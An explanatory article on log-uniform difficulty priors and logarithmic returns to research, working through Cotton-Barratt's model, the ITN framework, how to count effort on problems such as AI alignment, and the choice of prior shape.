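# Log-uniform difficulty priors and logarithmic returns to research

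## The question the model answers and the ideas it uses

A log-uniform difficulty prior is a tool for estimating how likely more work is to solve a research problem when nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how much work the problem needs. The person making the estimate gives each order of magnitude the same probability. For example, they assign equal probabilities to the problem needing 1,000 to 10,000 years of researchers' time, 10,000 to 100,000 years, and 100,000 to a million years. Every doubling of the total work therefore adds the same chance of success, a pattern called logarithmic returns.

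People have to set budgets for such problems whether or not they have a method. A government, for example, has some idea how good cheap fusion power would be but little idea how hard it is to get. Whatever it spends implies some view of the odds, which is hard to check if nobody has written it down. *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (Grace, 2014) summarises a March 2014 interview in which Cotton-Barratt made this point. He was then lead researcher at the project, a small group that studied how to choose between causes.

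Plenty of large undertakings, unlike fusion, have costs we could estimate fairly well. Cotton-Barratt's example is giving a laptop to every child, which would be hard, but we could estimate the cost by counting the children, pricing the machines and adding delivery. We can't estimate the work needed to prove the Goldbach conjecture in this way. The conjecture, which Christian Goldbach put to Leonhard Euler in 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and it is still unproved. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, in which the two numbers need not be prime so long as each has an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats), as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). Even with this result, a proof of the original conjecture might be a year away or a century away.

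The researcher Fin Moorhouse draws a similar contrast in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024). Railway builders can usually guess the total effort to within a factor of two or three, but Pierre de Fermat could not have done that for the proof of his last theorem. For all he knew, another six months of concerted effort would have been enough, though the proof took more than three centuries.

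### Difficulty as a threshold

To quantify this kind of ignorance, Cotton-Barratt starts with a deliberately crude model of a problem. *Effort* is the total resources that everyone has ever put into the problem, measured here in researcher-years, though dollars would also work. *Difficulty*, or D, is the total effort at which the problem goes from entirely unsolved to completely solved.

Once the problem is solved, a graph of success against effort is a single step, flat at zero up to D and flat at one afterwards. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, was on the lower part of such a step for 167 years until a mathematician, Alpöge, and Anthropic's model Claude proved it in November 2026, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Before the solution, nobody knows where the step is.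 Averaging over its possible positions gives a smooth slope, which the model describes.

The picture suits proofs well, because ninety-nine of the hundred steps needed to prove a theorem are worth far less than all hundred if nobody ever finds the last one. But a cash transfer to a poor family does good whether or not anyone ever reaches the remaining families, so the picture is a bad fit for extreme poverty, where value builds up gradually. Many real problems lie between these two, and *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* lists the value of partial solutions among the things the simple model misses. For these problems, the model underestimates the value of work that stops short of a full solution.

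### The prior and the formula

A *prior* is a probability distribution that somebody holds before seeing the evidence. Here the distribution is over D, and the evidence is whether any work succeeds. Because the prior has to cover several orders of magnitude, a logarithmic scale is the natural choice. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, so the gap between 1,000 and 10,000 is as long as the gap between one million and ten million, because both are factors of ten.

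A *log-uniform prior* is flat on a logarithmic scale. Between a lower bound, x, and an upper bound, y, it gives equal probability to any two ranges of effort whose endpoints have the same ratio. If the bounds are 1,000 and 10 million, a log-uniform prior puts 25% of its probability above one million. An ordinary uniform prior puts 90% there, so using it in effect means assuming that the problem is almost certainly enormous.

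The chance of success now takes three short steps. On the logarithmic scale, the whole range has length log(y) − log(x), which equals log(y/x). By the time total effort reaches some amount z inside the range, it has covered a length of log(z/x). Since the prior is flat, the probability that D lies in the part already covered is just the covered length as a share of the whole:

**chance of success before effort z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)**

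Any base of logarithm gives the same answer. The chance is zero below x and reaches 100% at y, so the formula as it stands applies to problems that somebody could solve.

One example will run through everything that follows. Suppose that a problem's difficulty lies somewhere between x = 1,000 and y = 10 million researcher-years, and that the world has already spent 10,000 researcher-years on it without success. Seen from before any of that work, the chance that 10,000 researcher-years would be enough was log(10)/log(10,000), or 25%. (The failure itself is evidence, and it changes the odds for the next stretch of work. That update is a separate calculation.)

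| Total effort (researcher-years) | Effort added since the row above | Chance of success by this point, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | 0% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 75% |
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 100% |

Each row adds 25 percentage points and takes ten times as much effort as the row before. More generally, if total effort grows from z₀ to z₁, the chance of success rises by log(z₁/z₀)/log(y/x), so only the ratio of the two amounts matters. A doubling adds log(2)/log(10,000), about 7.5 points, whether it goes from 2,000 to 4,000 or from two million to four million. The range from x to y contains a little over thirteen doublings.

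Replacing the whole distribution with a single best guess can also lead a planner to misjudge the chance of success. The average difficulty under this prior is about 1.09 million researcher-years, far above the median of 100,000, because a few very hard possibilities pull the average up. A planner who took the average for the truth would conclude that 10,000 researcher-years had no chance of success, when the prior gives 25%. The same planner would be certain that a push from 1 million to 1.1 million would turn failure into success, but under the prior it adds only about one percentage point to the chance of success. The second error worries finm, who thinks people sometimes hear "the world is not quite on track, and an extra push would do it" and overestimate the chance that their own push will be decisive.

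### Luck and the fixed threshold

An obvious objection to D is that real problems don't take a fixed amount of resources to solve. One team finds the right idea by luck in its first year, while an equally good team never finds it. Cotton-Barratt concedes that luck matters and that resources are not all alike, but believes that allowing for this would not change the estimates much.

Luck that halves or doubles the effort a problem takes has little effect on the chance of success, because a factor of two is small compared with uncertainty spanning a factor of ten thousand. With such luck, the chance of success by effort z must lie between the formula's answers for half of z and twice z. In the running example, those answers are 7.5 points below and above the original. If good and bad luck are equally likely, the two effects cancel exactly, except near the ends of the range.

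Differences between resources are harder to dismiss. A year of work by a specialist and a year of work by a newcomer both count as one researcher-year, so if the mix shifts over time, a researcher-year represents a different amount of effort at different times. A wide prior doesn't fix this, because the problem is in how effort is counted.

### Where the idea came from

The model's immediate predecessor was a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general-purpose abilities. In *Predicting AGI* (2013), Benja Fallenstein, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alex Mennen, a student at Berkeley, asked what anyone could say about AGI's arrival while knowing so little. They tried to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needed, rather than when AGI would arrive. They compared this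 to predicting when a plane begins to taxi to the runway rather than when it takes off.

They proposed a Pareto distribution for the waiting time until then. This distribution is heavy-tailed and has no upper bound, and its tail falls off as a power of the waiting time. It puts a good deal of probability on the near future and still leaves room for a very long wait. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) quotes their practical conclusion that a Pareto distribution should lead people to put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median, such as a bell curve. Tom Davidson's later report on AI timelines, *Semi-informative priors*, has a similar starting point. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* describes the report as assuming that we know almost nothing about the details of AI development.

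Cotton-Barratt credits Fallenstein and Mennen and makes two changes to their approach. First, he replaces time with resources spent on the horizontal axis, so that the model applies to a funder deciding whether to spend more. Second, he adds the log-uniform prior alongside the Pareto distribution, as a rough approximation of a person's messier actual beliefs. He says the log-uniform prior is never exactly true and recommends it mainly because it is easy to work with.

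According to Grace, the work grew out of the Global Priorities Project's report on unprecedented technological risks, whose authors needed a way to evaluate action under uncertainty about costs. Cotton-Barratt presented the models in *Prioritising under uncertainty* (July 2014), a talk at All Souls College, Oxford, and then set them out in a series of posts. By the time of Cotton-Barratt's *Project overview* (February 2015), the series had moved from single problems to whole fields of research, and then to estimates of the cost-effectiveness of medical research.

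### Which problems the model is for

Cotton-Barratt has in mind one-off problems, which can take enormous effort to solve the first time but none to solve again. Research questions are the central case, but campaigns to change a law or an institution may also fit.

The problem should also lack a close *reference class*, a set of similar tasks that people already know how much work to expect from. Proofreading has one. Pages differ, but anyone who has proofread a few hundred can say about how long the next one will take. They can predict the time for a 100,000-word book even better, because the slow and quick pages average out. A log-uniform prior over four orders of magnitude would be a poor way to estimate that time.

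Cotton-Barratt warns that dividing a hard research problem into pieces, timing the first few, and extrapolating usually fails to give a good reference class. The pieces are seldom alike, and one may contain nearly all the difficulty, so someone who has finished nine of ten pieces may have done very little of the work.

Finally, the uncertainty has to be wide enough. Cotton-Barratt suggests checking that you don't give any tenfold band of difficulty, from some amount X to 10X, more than a 30% chance of containing D. The 30% threshold is adjustable. The running example passes, since each tenfold band holds 25%. A log-uniform prior that spans a factor of one thousand narrowly fails, because each tenfold band holds a third of the probability. It would have to span a factor of about 2,150 to pass. Someone who can justifiably narrow the range much further than that knows something about the problem,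 and should probably base the estimate on that knowledge.

### The ITN framework

The chance of success is only one part of deciding what to work on. Cotton-Barratt's model belongs to a wider method, the *ITN framework*, which estimates the value of one more person or dollar by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per proportional increase in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional increase that one more person or dollar brings. For example, one more researcher enlarges a field of 10 by 10% and a field of 10,000 by 0.01%.

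Holden Karnofsky developed the original framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt introduced the version with three ratios that multiply together in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry. The careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted it. Its article *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures tractability by the fraction of a problem that doubling the effort would solve, and counts a 10% chance of solving all of it the same as solving 10% of it for certain.

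By that convention, before any work starts, the running example has a tractability of about 7.5% for every doubling within the range. A log-uniform prior is therefore a reason to treat tractability as roughly constant as a field grows. The value of an extra researcher is then inversely proportional to the effort others have already put in.

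## Defining the problem and counting the effort

Counting the effort already put into a problem requires first deciding what the problem is, what unit to count in, and which past work counts as work on it. In the running example, the choice of past work alone can cut the estimated chance of success from 10% to 2%.

### What counts as solved

A proof or a counterexample would settle the Goldbach conjecture, but alignment, roughly the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, has several possible endpoints. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts it as solved once someone has built superintelligent AI agents and can safely get their main benefits, without AIs having seized control from people. Here, superintelligent means far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task.

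Carlsmith also describes stricter standards, such as staying safe forever or staying safe while keeping pace with extremely reckless competitors. People could instead avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents. That might take a lot of political effort and very little research, so it needs a separate estimate.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, sets a much nearer target in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Researchers only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. The model can then work on aligning superintelligence.

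Estimates of how hard alignment is depend on how it is defined. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic uses a scale of possible difficulties drawn by his colleague Chris Olah. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous question about the limits of efficient computation), to impossible. Hubinger puts alignment at the trivial or steam-engine end if it only means training away misbehaviour that people can easily detect, but it could be as hard as Apollo if it includes overseeing systems smarter than their overseers.

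*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) gives rough, AI-assisted estimates of the effort behind these labels. Making steam engines safe took about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. So 10,000 researcher-years would be at least a third of the work under the steam-engine definition and about 0.3% under the Apollo definition. Two people who agree on every fact about today's models could therefore differ by a factor of more than a hundred on the total effort required, because they define the problem differently.

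Different definitions of the problem probably explain part of the disagreement in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher in the article, quit an AI safety job because current strategies looked sufficient, while Leike and Hubinger both say the hard part, superhuman systems, is still to come. Part of the dispute is substantive, since Garriga-Alonso also expects developers to get many attempts and to learn from their failures. A sharper definition would at least separate disagreement about what the problem is from disagreement about how hard it will be to solve.

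Researchers also have to be able to recognise success. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt treats past failure as evidence about difficulty on that condition. A mathematician can check a proof, but Hubinger worries that overseers of smarter-than-human systems will have no ground truth to check against, because the systems' actions may be too complex to understand. Researchers in that position could solve the problem without knowing it, or wrongly announce that they had solved it.

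A single difficulty threshold leaves out the value of partial progress. If partial progress has value, one way to include it is to choose a milestone that is worth reaching by itself and give it its own difficulty and value. Leike's automated researcher is one candidate. Another is what Carlsmith calls handling the problem, where people build superintelligent agents but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematics. The planner then has to use the milestone's value in the estimate, and that value may be much smaller than the value of solving the whole problem.

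### Choosing a unit

Rescaling the unit of effort does not change the chance of success, because the formula uses only ratios. If a researcher-year costs $200,000, the running example's range becomes $200 million to $2 trillion, and the effort so far becomes $2 billion. Another $2 billion then has the same chance of success as another 10,000 researcher-years. The choice of unit matters when the exchange rate between units changes over time, or when one unit leaves out something needed to solve the problem.

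Counting researcher-years leaves out equipment, computing power and software. Leike reports an informal poll from around November 2025 in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. This implies that a year of work with the tools was worth about 1.1 to 1.3 years without them. This ratio has presumably risen as the tools have improved, so a headcount understates recent effort compared with older effort. If AI systems do most of the research, a count of human researchers will miss most of the effort.

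Measuring effort in dollars includes computing and equipment but leaves out unpaid work. Neither dollars nor person-years show whether there is a shortage of people able to do the work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the total effort needed for P versus NP at very roughly 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, which overlaps with the range for steam-engine safety. But few people are able to work on P versus NP, so doubling the budget might not come close to doubling the useful work.

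Quality-adjusted researcher-years are meant to be a better measure of effort. The estimator picks a standard, such as a year of work by an experienced research scientist, and weights every other year relative to it. But someone has to judge which work was useful before anyone has seen the solution.

The weights must also apply to future work. Suppose a critic thinks that 90% of past work in the running example was irrelevant, and so counts 1,000 useful researcher-years instead of 10,000. If the critic keeps the same range and counts new work in full, another 10,000 years appear to have a 26% chance of success, which is higher than if all the past work had been useful. But if 90% of the new work will be irrelevant as well, it adds only 1,000 useful years, and the chance is 7.5%. The 26% figure is right only for someone who can direct all the new work to the part that matters.

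### Which past work counts

Counting more past work, unlike changing the unit, changes the ratios in the formula. In the running example, another 10,000 researcher-years would double the total and, given the failure so far, would have about a 10% chance of solving the problem. If 90,000 researcher-years of earlier, related work should also count, the same 10,000 would increase the total by only a tenth, and the chance would fall to about 2%.

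The two estimates describe the same situation, but they differ because a prior that is flat over the logarithm of dedicated effort isn't flat over the logarithm of dedicated and related effort together. Someone who kept the first prior and added 90,000 to the effort so far and to every possible difficulty would still get 10%. So the range and the effort so far must count the same work, and the estimator has to decide which total they are ignorant about.

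A reasonable test for whether earlier work counts as effort on a problem is whether the people solving the problem would have had to do that work themselves if nobody else had. Taken literally, this test would include the invention of arithmetic, so it's better to count only work fairly specific to the problem. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* roughly follows this rule. It counts the development of thermodynamics towards steam-engine safety. For alignment, it counts only the parts of learning theory that help people understand language models well enough to make them safe.

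Even with a rule, the totals vary a lot. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years in the steam-engine estimate, and everything else adds 2,600 to 9,500. Inspection mostly repeats a known task, so the total without inspectors is arguably the better comparison for research. The start date makes little difference to the Apollo total, because all the rocketry before NASA makes up only about 3% of it.

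Estimates of the effort going into alignment usually start with a headcount. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were working on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. McAleese included teams working full-time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and acknowledged that this could miss many people who work on safety some of the time.

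McAleese's figures for past years are also uncertain. The new figures are higher than the old ones, partly because the new dataset includes more organisations. The new method also assumes that each organisation has always had its current number of staff. One reader took the upward revisions as a sign that the present count is still 50–100% too low. Another remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, when McAleese's model gave about 50, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Errors in these yearly figures affect any estimate of total effort.

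*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* counts effort more broadly, including part-time and academic work, and gives a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. In the running example, 10,000 more researcher-years would have a 17% chance of success if effort so far were 3,600 person-years, and 5% if it were 27,000. That difference is large for a budget but small compared with the disagreement over what alignment means.

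Research in neighbouring fields is harder to count. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) starts with roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then estimates how much of their work is relevant to long-term safety, either directly or through overlap with short-term safety and with making systems more capable. Even after an 80% discount for work that wasn't aimed at the problem, the estimated academic contribution is about as large as the dedicated field's. The post presents the particular numbers with low confidence.

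A critic replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work by value. This barely changes the estimate of total effort. If dedicated researchers did 10,000 researcher-years of work, the total is 20,000 on the post's view and about 14,300 on the critic's.

| Past work counted in the running example | Effort so far (researcher-years) | Chance of success from 10,000 more |
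|---|---|---|
| Dedicated work only | 10,000 | 10% |
| Dedicated work, plus neighbouring work that makes up 30% of the total | 14,300 | 8% |
| Dedicated work, plus an equal amount of neighbouring work | 20,000 | 6.5% |
| Dedicated work, plus 90,000 years of related work | 100,000 | 2% |

An estimator can therefore discount neighbouring work roughly, as long as they know whether it's comparable in size to the dedicated work or ten times larger.

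Past effort may also have gone into the wrong approach. The economist Nicholas Wu, in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), models someone who divides a fixed budget of effort among approaches of unknown quality. Only good approaches can succeed, so a failure might mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. We would learn less about a new approach from ten thousand years spent on one doomed approach than from the same effort spread over many, even though both count as the same amount of effort in the simple model.

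### Matching the problem to the effort

When an ITN estimate includes the chance of success, the effort it counts must be for the same problem whose importance it measures. Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, describes several ways to get this wrong in *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (back-of-the-envelope calculations), published in August 2025. Lizka thinks such estimates work best for quick comparisons of narrow, similar problems, such as malaria and diabetes, and deserve less trust as the problems get broader or it gets harder to picture solving them.

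One error is to define the problem broadly when estimating its importance but narrowly when counting the effort spent on it. Lizka's example is improving institutional decision-making. Someone might estimate its importance by how much good would follow if the world's key institutions were saner, but count only the people who work under the label "institutional decision-making". That leaves out everyone else who makes those institutions saner, so the field looks more neglected than it is. In the running example, counting 10,000 researcher-years when the right total is 100,000 would overstate the chance of success nearly fivefold.

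The estimator can fix this by defining the problem to match the work they are willing to count. For example, they might narrow "preparing for an intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, to "understanding the issues that an intelligence explosion would raise", and lower its importance to match. They could instead count all the relevant work, or keep the broad problem and cut tractability heavily. Any of these makes the estimate consistent, but narrowing the problem requires guessing how much of the broad problem's value belongs to the narrow one, and that guess may be no more reliable than the number it replaces.

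Counting all the old work in a field against a new technique can hide the easy gains it opens up. Lizka suggests treating the new opportunity as its own problem, as one might assess fracking by the oil and gas deposits it makes newly accessible. This helps when people can say what the technique makes possible, but they often can't for an untried research idea.

The right measure of importance also depends on the kind of work. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* illustrates this with cash transfers to people in extreme poverty. Somebody scaling up an existing programme should ask how badly off each recipient is, while an inventor should ask about the size of the whole problem the invention could help to solve. The log-uniform model is mostly for inventors, so counting the whole problem can be legitimate if the invention could reach all of it.

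An approach often can't solve the whole of the underlying problem. Lizka calls this a hard upper limit, meaning that even unlimited spending on the approach may solve only a fraction of the problem. Lizka doubts, for instance, that any amount of technical alignment research could nearly eliminate the risk from rogue AI agents. If an approach could secure at most a quarter of a problem's value, then a 10% chance of complete success at the approach is worth at most 2.5% of that value. The estimator should count only the part of the problem that the approach could solve. This works well when the limit is roughly known, but for broad and speculative problems the limit may be the most uncertain number in the estimate.

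Ignoring the limit can make almost any cause look better, through a trick Lizka calls the "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose a project aims to vaccinate 100 people. An advocate finds another 100,000 unvaccinated people who are extremely hard to reach, perhaps because they live in a war zone, and redefines the project's problem to include them. Importance rises about a thousandfold. Neglectedness hardly changes, because almost nobody was working on the new group. The advocate then cuts tractability by at most a factor of 100, based on a rule of thumb that the tractability of most problems varies by no more than that. The project now looks at least ten times better, even though the money still goes to the same 100 people.

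The mistake is in the tractability step. A grant that would vaccinate ten people solves 10% of the original problem and about 0.01% of the enlarged one. Importance rose by a factor of a thousand and tractability fell by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. The rule of thumb keeps them from cancelling because it was never meant for a problem that somebody has enlarged by adding parts they can't reach.

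This kind of error can be inadvertent, and Lizka admits to having made it about preparing for an intelligence explosion, where a natural description of success might include the ideal use of resources across many galaxies. The proposed defence is to compare problems of similar breadth, ideally by replacing a broad problem with the part where the new money would go. If some work helps with many parts of a broad problem at once, Lizka would instead estimate that work as its own problem.

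Lizka's other suggestion is to skip the ITN framework and ask what a particular project would achieve. For AI safety, that could mean imagining about 400 more people like those already in the field and comparing their likely output with what the field produced in the past year. This avoids most of the boundary errors and suits work that yields useful results every year. It helps less with an all-or-nothing problem, because a year's output may be little evidence of how near the threshold is. The estimator still has to estimate the chance of success, and so must decide how much past work to count.

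## Choosing the shape of the prior

After settling what the problem is and how much work has already gone into it, an estimator must decide how to distribute probability over its possible difficulties. Two arguments support distributing it evenly over orders of magnitude. The first is based on the principle that beliefs about difficulty shouldn't depend on the unit of effort. The second requires only that the estimator be very unsure of the order of magnitude, and it is easier to defend.

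### The argument from units

Suppose Ann and Ben are equally ignorant about how hard a problem is. Ann counts effort in researcher-years and Ben in researcher-months, so a difficulty of D for Ann is 12D for Ben. Each describes their beliefs with a *density*, a function p that gives the probability per unit of effort at each possible difficulty.

Ann and Ben should agree about the same facts. If Ann gives some probability to a difficulty between 5,000 and 5,001 researcher-years, Ben should give the same probability to 60,000 to 60,012 researcher-months. Ben's interval contains 12 units where Ann's contains one, so Ann's density there must be 12 times Ben's. And if they really are equally ignorant, they should both use the same function p. Putting the two demands together gives:

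**p(D) = 12 × p(12D)**

The same reasoning works for weeks, decades or any other unit, so the equation must hold with any positive number q in place of 12. Setting D to 1 then gives p(q) = p(1)/q, so the density must be proportional to 1/D, which is the log-uniform prior. Integrating it from a to b gives a probability proportional to log(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of b to a.

In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Jaynes (1968) made this argument using two observers who time the same random events with clocks that run at different speeds. He credited the 1/D rule to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who had defended it because it keeps its form when a quantity is replaced by its square or any other power. Jeffreys applied the rule to any quantity known to be positive, but Jaynes thought it was right only for those whose scale is unknown.

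Without bounds, the 1/D density isn't a probability distribution. It gives every doubling the same probability, and there are infinitely many doublings between zero and infinity. If that probability is positive, the total is infinite, and if it is zero, the total is zero, so the total can't be 100%.

Jaynes replied that complete ignorance of scale is an idealisation. No practical problem stays the same when rescaled from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy, so the argument from units holds only across the range where the estimator has no view. If the estimator knows only that D lies between two bounds, Jaynes's method keeps the 1/D density and cuts it off at those bounds. For the running example, with bounds of 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, the density is 1/(9.21 × D), where 9.21 is the natural logarithm of 10,000.

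But the bounds break the symmetry the argument relied on. Ann's density now starts at 1,000 and Ben's at 12,000, so they no longer use the same function. The philosopher of science Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, finds a fault in the argument even without the bounds. Someone who measures in minutes and someone who measures in seconds both know that the figure in minutes will be a sixtieth of the figure in seconds. They are therefore not in the same state of knowledge, and Jaynes's demand that they use the same function is merely plausible.

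Norton seems right about this, because anyone who knows what a researcher-year is already knows something about the scale of research problems. The argument from units makes 1/D a natural default inside the range, but it doesn't show that someone who doesn't know a problem's difficulty must adopt it.

### A weaker argument

Cotton-Barratt gives an argument for a log-uniform prior that doesn't need complete ignorance. It starts from his check that no tenfold band of difficulty holds more than about 30% of the probability. Being unsure about many things tends to smooth the estimator's probability curve over the logarithm of difficulty. The curve will probably have a single hump unless the estimator has several distinct ideas about how someone might solve the problem. The 30% limit keeps that hump broad, so it is nearly flat over any short stretch, such as one doubling, and a log-uniform prior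 is a fair approximation there. Over the central part of the range, he expects the log-uniform prior to be off by not much more than a factor of two.

A log-normal prior, under which the logarithm of difficulty follows a bell curve, is a good test of this claim. One with the same average and spread on the log scale as the prior in the running example is centred on 100,000 researcher-years, with a standard deviation of 1.15 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 14. The flat prior has a height of 25% per tenfold band. The bell curve peaks at 35% and stays within a factor of two of the flat prior for about 3.3 of the four orders of magnitude. At the two ends, it is less than a third as high as the flat prior. This curve narrowly fails the 30% check because its central band holds about a third of the probability, and a curve broad enough to pass would be flatter.

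The smoothness assumption matters as much as the 30% check. Suppose someone knows four candidate methods, which would take 2,000, 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million researcher-years, and gives each a 25% chance of being the one that works with the least effort. These beliefs pass the check. Yet after 10,000 researcher-years of failure, doubling the effort has a 33% chance of success, and doubling it again has none. Someone with particular methods in mind should work directly from the effort each would take.

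### Three shapes compared

A third candidate is the Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen used for the wait until researchers know how far away AGI is. If z is the effort so far, the probability that the difficulty is greater than some larger amount d is (z/d)^α. A larger α makes this probability fall faster as d increases.

An argument about units also supports the Pareto distribution. If changing the unit can multiply the density by a constant, the density can be any power of D, and cutting this power law off at z gives a Pareto distribution. Fallenstein and Mennen justify the distribution differently, by assuming that success has the same unknown chance in every unit of time. The longer failure continues, the more probable it becomes that this chance is very small, which produces a heavy tail.

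The table shows what the three shapes imply for the running example after 10,000 researcher-years of failure. For each shape, the estimator removes the difficulties that failure has ruled out and rescales the remaining probability to 100%. The Pareto exponent is 0.152.

| Total effort reached (researcher-years) | Log-uniform | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (double) | 10% | 9.8% | 10% |
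| 100,000 (tenfold) | 33% | 38% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 (hundredfold) | 67% | 76% | 50% |
| 10,000,000 (thousandfold) | 100% | 95% | 65% |

The three priors agree closely about the next doubling, partly because of the numbers chosen. The Pareto prior gives 10% only with an exponent of 0.152. An exponent of 0.5 would give 29%, and an exponent of 1 would give 50%. The log-normal figure depends partly on where 10,000 researcher-years falls on the curve. After 100,000 researcher-years without success, the next doubling would have a 15% chance of success under the log-uniform prior and 21% under the log-normal. That difference is still small compared with most other errors in such an estimate.

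Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating the exponent from a very broad class of problems that people have already solved. He also thinks most people would find it easier to judge an upper bound on difficulty than an exponent. Either can be converted into the other, because near the effort so far, z, a log-uniform prior with upper bound y behaves like a Pareto distribution with exponent 1/ln(y/z). An upper bound a thousand times the effort so far corresponds to an exponent of 0.145.

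The shapes give very different predictions at higher levels of effort. Suppose total effort reaches a million researcher-years and the problem is still unsolved. The next doubling then has a 30% chance of success under the log-uniform prior and 33% under the log-normal, because both treat difficulties far above 10 million as unlikely or impossible. Under the Pareto distribution, the chance is still 10%, as it is after any amount of failure. Today's Pareto estimate also leaves a 10% chance that the problem needs more than 38 billion researcher-years, more than four years of work by everyone alive. The shape therefore hardly matters to a funder considering the next doubling from today's total, but it matters a lot to someone asking whether a century of much larger budgets would be enough.

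### Which quantity to treat evenly

All three shapes are broad on a logarithmic scale, and a critic can ask why anyone should use that scale. Someone who knows nothing about D could just as well spread belief evenly over D itself. Or they could spread it evenly over 1/D, which is the share of the problem's difficulty that one researcher-year covers. Each choice treats the possibilities equally in its own terms. With the running example's range and the same 10,000 researcher-years of failure, they give these answers:

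| Belief spread evenly over | Chance of success in the next doubling | Chance by a hundredfold effort |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1% | 10% |
| log D | 10% | 67% |
| 1/D | 50% | 99% |

These differences are far larger than those between the log-uniform, log-normal and Pareto estimates. They come from a problem long raised as an objection to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should assign equal probability to outcomes when they have no reason to favor one over another.

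Norton illustrates it with a puzzle about a glass of wine and water, in which neither liquid is more than twice the other. Spreading belief evenly over the ratio of water to wine, from 1/2 to 2, gives a two-thirds chance that there is more water. Spreading it evenly over the ratio of wine to water instead, which describes the same glass, gives a two-thirds chance that there is more wine.

A log-uniform prior gives a probability of one half whichever ratio is used, so it avoids this contradiction. Jeffreys noticed that it also gives consistent answers when somebody replaces a quantity with one of its powers. But the wine puzzle isn't enough to justify choosing it because, as Norton points out, many other priors also treat the two ratios alike. One example is a bell curve on the log scale, centred on equal amounts.

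Cotton-Barratt's 30% check gives a more practical answer to the critic. Spreading belief evenly over D puts 90% of the probability in the highest tenfold band, between one million and 10 million, while spreading it evenly over 1/D puts 90% in the lowest, between 1,000 and 10,000. Very few people who call a problem's difficulty unknown would accept either distribution once they saw these figures. The check favours ratios from the start, because it uses tenfold bands. But it tests what the estimator believes, so it doesn't need a principle for turning ignorance into numbers.

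The check helps less when both candidates are broad on a log scale. Suppose the field in the running example is 20 years old and its total effort doubles every five years, so it will reach 10 million researcher-years in about 50 years. A prior that is flat over the logarithm of effort gives a 10% chance of success in the next five years. A prior that is flat over the logarithm of the field's age, from 20 to 70 years, gives an 18% chance. The two priors would match if effort grew as a power of the field's age, but they differ when it grows exponentially.

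For research, effort is usually the better choice, since an unsolved problem stays unsolved if everyone stops working on it. Sometimes it isn't clear which input matters, though. Davidson's report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy uses separate distributions for the time spent on AI research, the number of researchers and the amount of computing power. In its most sophisticated version, Davidson assigns a weight to each distribution, then adjusts the weights to reflect that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. This avoids relying on one input, but it still requires choosing the starting weights.

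### The same dispute about the origin of life

Astronomers have argued about the same choice for years. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, which seems to suggest that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tested how strongly this early start supports that conclusion. They assumed that life starts at random on a planet like the young Earth, at a constant but unknown rate. The average wait is one divided by this rate, and it is much like the difficulty of a research problem, with time in place of effort.

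Life's early start on Earth is weaker evidence that life starts easily than it looks. Intelligent life took nearly four billion years to evolve here. If it always takes about that long, people could only find themselves on a planet where life began early, however rare such planets are. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life took at most 200 million years to appear, and could have taken up to three billion and still produced observers by now. An early start is then about 15 times as probable if life starts easily as if it hardly ever starts. In their conservative cases, the ratio is only 1.1.

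They tried spreading belief evenly over the rate at which life starts, over the average wait, and over the logarithm of the rate. The first prior made life look easy to start and the second made it look hard, and in both cases the conclusion almost exactly matched the prior. The evidence had much effect only on the logarithmic prior. When that prior covers rates from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years, it gives a 50% chance that the rate is below one per billion years. In the optimistic case, the evidence cut this to about 12%.

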